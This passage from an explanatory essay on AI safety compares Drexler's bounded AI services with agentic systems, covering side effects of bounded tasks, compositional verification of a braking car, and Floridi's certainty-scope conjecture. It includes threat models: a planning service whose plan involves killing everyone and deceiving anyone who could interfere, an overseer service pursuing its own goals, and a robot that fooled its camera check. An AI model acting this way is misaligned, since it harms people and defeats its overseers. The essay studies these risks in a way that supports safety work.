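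However, many of these examples concern choices made during training. An AI could choose its own experiments while learning to recognise useful drugs, and afterwards answer only "useful" or "not useful". This fits Drexler's separation between developing a service and using it, since an agent could help to create a service that has only a short list of outputs.

The pressure to make finished products more agentic is harder to avoid. Gwern gives the example of YouTube, which replaced a system that predicted the next video with one that learned from the effects of its recommendations. One of its researchers called this the largest improvement from a single launch in two years. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the companion site to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book about AI risk, argues that companies are making models more agentic because their customers want it. It adds that training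 a model to be more effective tends to make it behave more like an agent anyway.

Ngo argues that CAIS faces a dilemma because powerful services are hard to make safe individually, while weak ones are hard to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent. He expects companies to remove people from the process once the people no longer improve the results. For example, if a chief executive can't improve on an AI's strategy, the company may let the AI run the business and tell it to maximise profits. According to Ngo, Drexler agrees that this would be dangerous and considers it more relevant than other threats.

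Another critic expected that the hardest tasks at any given time would need a structured system of several parts. As computing power and data grew, a single trained system would take over those tasks, and people would build structured systems for harder ones.

Tests of recent agents suggest that how much ability an agent loses depends on what developers fix in advance. On Li and colleagues' tasks, which require changes of plan, GPT-4o completed none with CaMeL's fixed plans, but almost as many with KAIROS as without protection. Fixing an agent's possible effects therefore seems to limit it much less than fixing its plans, although KAIROS left many decisions to a language model.

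### Just paint the cars pink

A bounded task can also be hard to state. Arbital's *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* considers a very capable AI asked to paint every car on Earth pink. The AI might also paint everything that could count as a car, use a cheap but poisonous paint, or build self-replicating machines that carry on after the last car is painted. The request has a clear end point, but it is hard to specify that the AI should just paint the cars and do nothing else.

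One idea is to make the AI avoid all large effects, which might be easier to define than harmful ones. But if the AI counts every change to the world as an effect, it has a reason to prevent changes that would have happened anyway, and in the extreme case to freeze everything in place. If it instead tries to leave the world as it would have been without the AI, it may cancel out the benefits of its own work. Arbital also mentions an AI that alters people's brains so that they don't notice the pink cars.

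Another idea is mild optimisation, in which the AI stops once it has done the job reasonably well. This would make the AI less likely to search for loopholes in a rule about side effects. The rule would also have to prevent the AI from building a second AI that tries harder, and Arbital lists this as an open problem.

These cases are hypothetical, but a much weaker robot showed a similar fault. In a comment on Arbital's page, a researcher retells a colleague's account of training a robot to put a block into a slot. The robot learned to hold the block where it appeared on camera to be in the slot, although it was far away. The colleague's team apparently fixed this by also giving the robot the positions of its joints.

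Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* still describes limited tasks as easier than giving an AI a complete account of human values. The AI can ask questions along the way, and it needs no more power than the job requires. The article calls this improvement a step from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult". It also reports Yudkowsky's advice to list the problems of an unrestricted agent first, because people who start with limited tasks may overlook some of them.

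A critic commenting on Arbital's article thought an AI could instead learn to predict which actions its user would object to. An AI doesn't need a full theory of human values to recognise, for example, that people don't want to die. The critic also warned that asking a person about every important decision would soon be impractical. The reply was that a powerful search for plans might find one that the person would mistakenly approve and that would then kill them.

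A closed list of outputs avoids the problem only if people know what each output does. A machine whose single action is to spray one car in a sealed booth can't paint anything outside the booth. An AI that writes plans for other machines has no such physical limit, even if each plan is short and takes only an hour to write.

### How guarantees combine

When engineers can state each part's job precisely, they can combine proofs with a method called assume-guarantee reasoning. Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu (2018), in *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components*, extend it to systems that contain neural networks. The simplest rule has two steps:

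1. Prove that the first part has property P as long as assumption A holds.
2. Prove that the second part always makes A true.

The two parts together then have property P, and nobody has to analyse every combination of their states.

The rule can fail when two parts rely on each other. Suppose each part's output is guaranteed to be correct whenever the other's is. Both outputs can then be wrong without violating either guarantee. The rule does work if each part is guaranteed to give a correct output at the next step whenever the other's outputs have been correct so far. If both parts start with correct outputs, it follows by induction that all their later outputs are correct.

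Păsăreanu and colleagues illustrate the method with a car that should stop at a red light. A neural network labels the camera image, and the braking system responds to the label:

- **Network:** if the image shows a red light, the label is "red".
- **Brakes and vehicle:** if the label is "red", the car stops within three seconds.
- **Whole system:** if the image shows a red light, the car stops within three seconds.

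The third statement follows from the first two. The braking system can be proved safe without analysing images, but the network's guarantee is much harder to obtain. There are more than 10^4,000,000 possible colour images of 1,000 by 600 pixels, and no formula defines which of them show a red light.

The researchers therefore look for regions where the network is predictable. They group nearby training examples that share the same correct label, then draw a boundary around each group. A verifier such as Reluplex checks whether the network gives that label everywhere inside the boundary. If the check fails, the verifier may still be able to rule out a particular mistake, such as labelling a green light red, while allowing the less serious mistake of labelling it yellow.

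They had tested this technique on ACAS Xu, starting from about 2.7 million example encounters. They proved that the network never gives a wrong label in 125 regions and never gives particular wrong labels in another 52. One region covers all inputs whose five scaled values differ from those of a central point by a total of no more than 0.28, and there the network always advises "clear of conflict."

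A combined proof of this kind for the car would cover only images inside the proved regions. An image of a red light in unusual weather might lie outside all of them. Păsăreanu and colleagues recommend a monitor that recognises such images and makes the car take a safe action. But if many ordinary images lie outside the regions, the car will keep stopping unnecessarily.

### A car that stops too late

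Suppose engineers have overcome that difficulty, and the network labels every red light correctly and instantly. The car is travelling at 15 metres per second, or about 34 miles per hour, and its brakes can reduce its speed by 6 metres per second every second. It therefore stops in 2.5 seconds, well within the limit, and travels 18.75 metres in that time. Now the light turns red when the car is 15 metres from the stop line:

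| Part | Specification | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Network | Label a red light "red" | Correct label at once |
| Brakes and vehicle | Stop within 3 seconds of the label | Stops after 2.5 seconds |
| Whole car | Don't enter the intersection on red | Stops 3.75 metres past the line |

Both parts meet their specifications, and the combined proof that the car stops within three seconds is also correct. But both teams assumed that the car would be far enough from the line when the light changed, and neither wrote this down. For a speed v, a deceleration a and a delay r before the brakes respond, the distance d has to satisfy

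d ≥ v × r + v² / (2a)

With a delay of 0.2 seconds, the car would need 21.75 metres.

Păsăreanu and colleagues note that a real specification would also have to mention distance, which they leave out to keep the example simple. That distance condition would limit the rule to lights close enough to matter. The additional condition above concerns lights that are too close.

Writing down the assumption doesn't make it true, because the car doesn't control when the light changes. The designers could add a rule for amber lights. If the car is at least 18.75 metres from the line when the light turns amber, it brakes. If it is closer, it continues at the same speed and reaches the line within 1.25 seconds. If we ignore delays, the car then never crosses the line on red as long as amber lasts longer than 1.25 seconds. The proof now depends on how long amber lasts, which the designers can check with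 the road authority.

Software agents have failed in the same way. When one CaMeL agent sent another a request for help, each agent's protection depended on the instructions being trustworthy, but nothing in the connection between them ensured that they were.

### Safe parts and a dangerous plan

Engineers can correct the specifications involved in these failures. But in a system of general AI services, the danger may come from something that no service's specification covers. Critics of CAIS discussed a system in which one service thinks for an hour and writes a plan, and another carries out the next step of whatever plan it receives. Both tasks are bounded, but together the services can attempt almost anything.

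One participant argued that the combination would have no long-term goals of its own, because neither service does. Another answered that the goals could be in the plan. A service asked to cure cancer might write a plan that involves killing everyone and deceiving anyone who could interfere. The plan would be just as dangerous even though the service stopped after an hour.

The first participant accepted this but thought the problem would be easier to handle, since people or other services can inspect a written plan before anyone carries it out. This is an advantage over a plan hidden inside a neural network, but only while people keep inspecting plans and can understand them, and pressure for speed works against both.

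A person or system also has to choose which services to combine. Ngo worries most about an overseer service that does this for any task. It would need broad knowledge of the world and might have to supervise a project for years, so it could hardly be as narrow as a translation service. If it had goals of its own, it could use all the other services to pursue them. Drexler would probably propose building the overseer from bounded services too, as Ngo expects, but that again raises the question of whether such a system can compete.

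Verified limits on the individual services would still help. If no service can send money without approval, the overseer can't do so through any of them. But such limits can't guarantee that a long series of permitted actions has a result people want.

### Does certainty always cost scope?

Floridi (2025), in *A Conjecture on a Fundamental Trade-Off between Certainty and Scope*, proposes a general law behind these difficulties. It says that no AI system can be both provably free of errors and able to handle the full variety of the real world. For a system M with possible inputs I and possible outputs O, he defines:

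certainty C(M) = 1 − the highest probability of an error on any input

scope S(M) = K(I) + K(O)

K is Kolmogorov complexity, as in Hasan's theorem, but applied to a whole set of inputs or outputs. The conjecture is that for every "sufficiently expressive" system,

C(M) × S(M) ≤ k

where k is a constant between 0 and 1 that is the same for all such systems.

Floridi presents this as an open conjecture. He relates it to known results, including the undecidability of checking arbitrary programs, but doesn't derive it from them. If he had to choose, he would expect it to remain an observed regularity rather than become a theorem.

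The formula has serious problems as it stands. A calculator that adds single digits perfectly has a certainty of 1, so its scope would have to be below 1, but describing its inputs and outputs takes more than one bit. Floridi excludes trivial devices by requiring systems to be sufficiently expressive, but he doesn't define how expressive they must be. The compression library that Claude proved correct would be hard to dismiss as trivial.

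For language models, the formula has the opposite weakness. If a model always fails on even one prompt, its certainty is 0, so the product is also 0 and the inequality holds whatever the model's scope.

Kolmogorov complexity is also a poor measure of scope. The set of all texts of up to a million characters can be described very briefly, while a list of a thousand random telephone numbers takes much longer to describe. By this measure, a program that accepts only those numbers could have a wider range of inputs than a chatbot.

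Floridi corrected mistakes that Alberto Messina found in an earlier version of the formula. Messina also suggested using Shannon information, which measures how unpredictable the inputs and outputs are. This measure would rank the chatbot above the list of telephone numbers, but the calculator would still break the rule, since a random pair of digits carries about 6.6 bits.

The informal idea is more convincing than the formula, because broad systems are harder to verify than narrow ones. However, a system that must supply a Lean proof with each answer partly avoids the trade-off. In exchange, it sometimes gives no answer, which would be an error under Floridi's definition unless the specification allows it.

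Floridi recommends a layered design, with verified components at the core and broader, less reliable ones around them. His example is a car with a verified braking controller and a neural network that interprets camera images. How much the core protects people depends on how much it relies on the outer layer's output. The braking controller won't stop the car at a red light that the network has labelled green. A verified action list, however, can block a forbidden payment even if the language model has misinterpreted the request.
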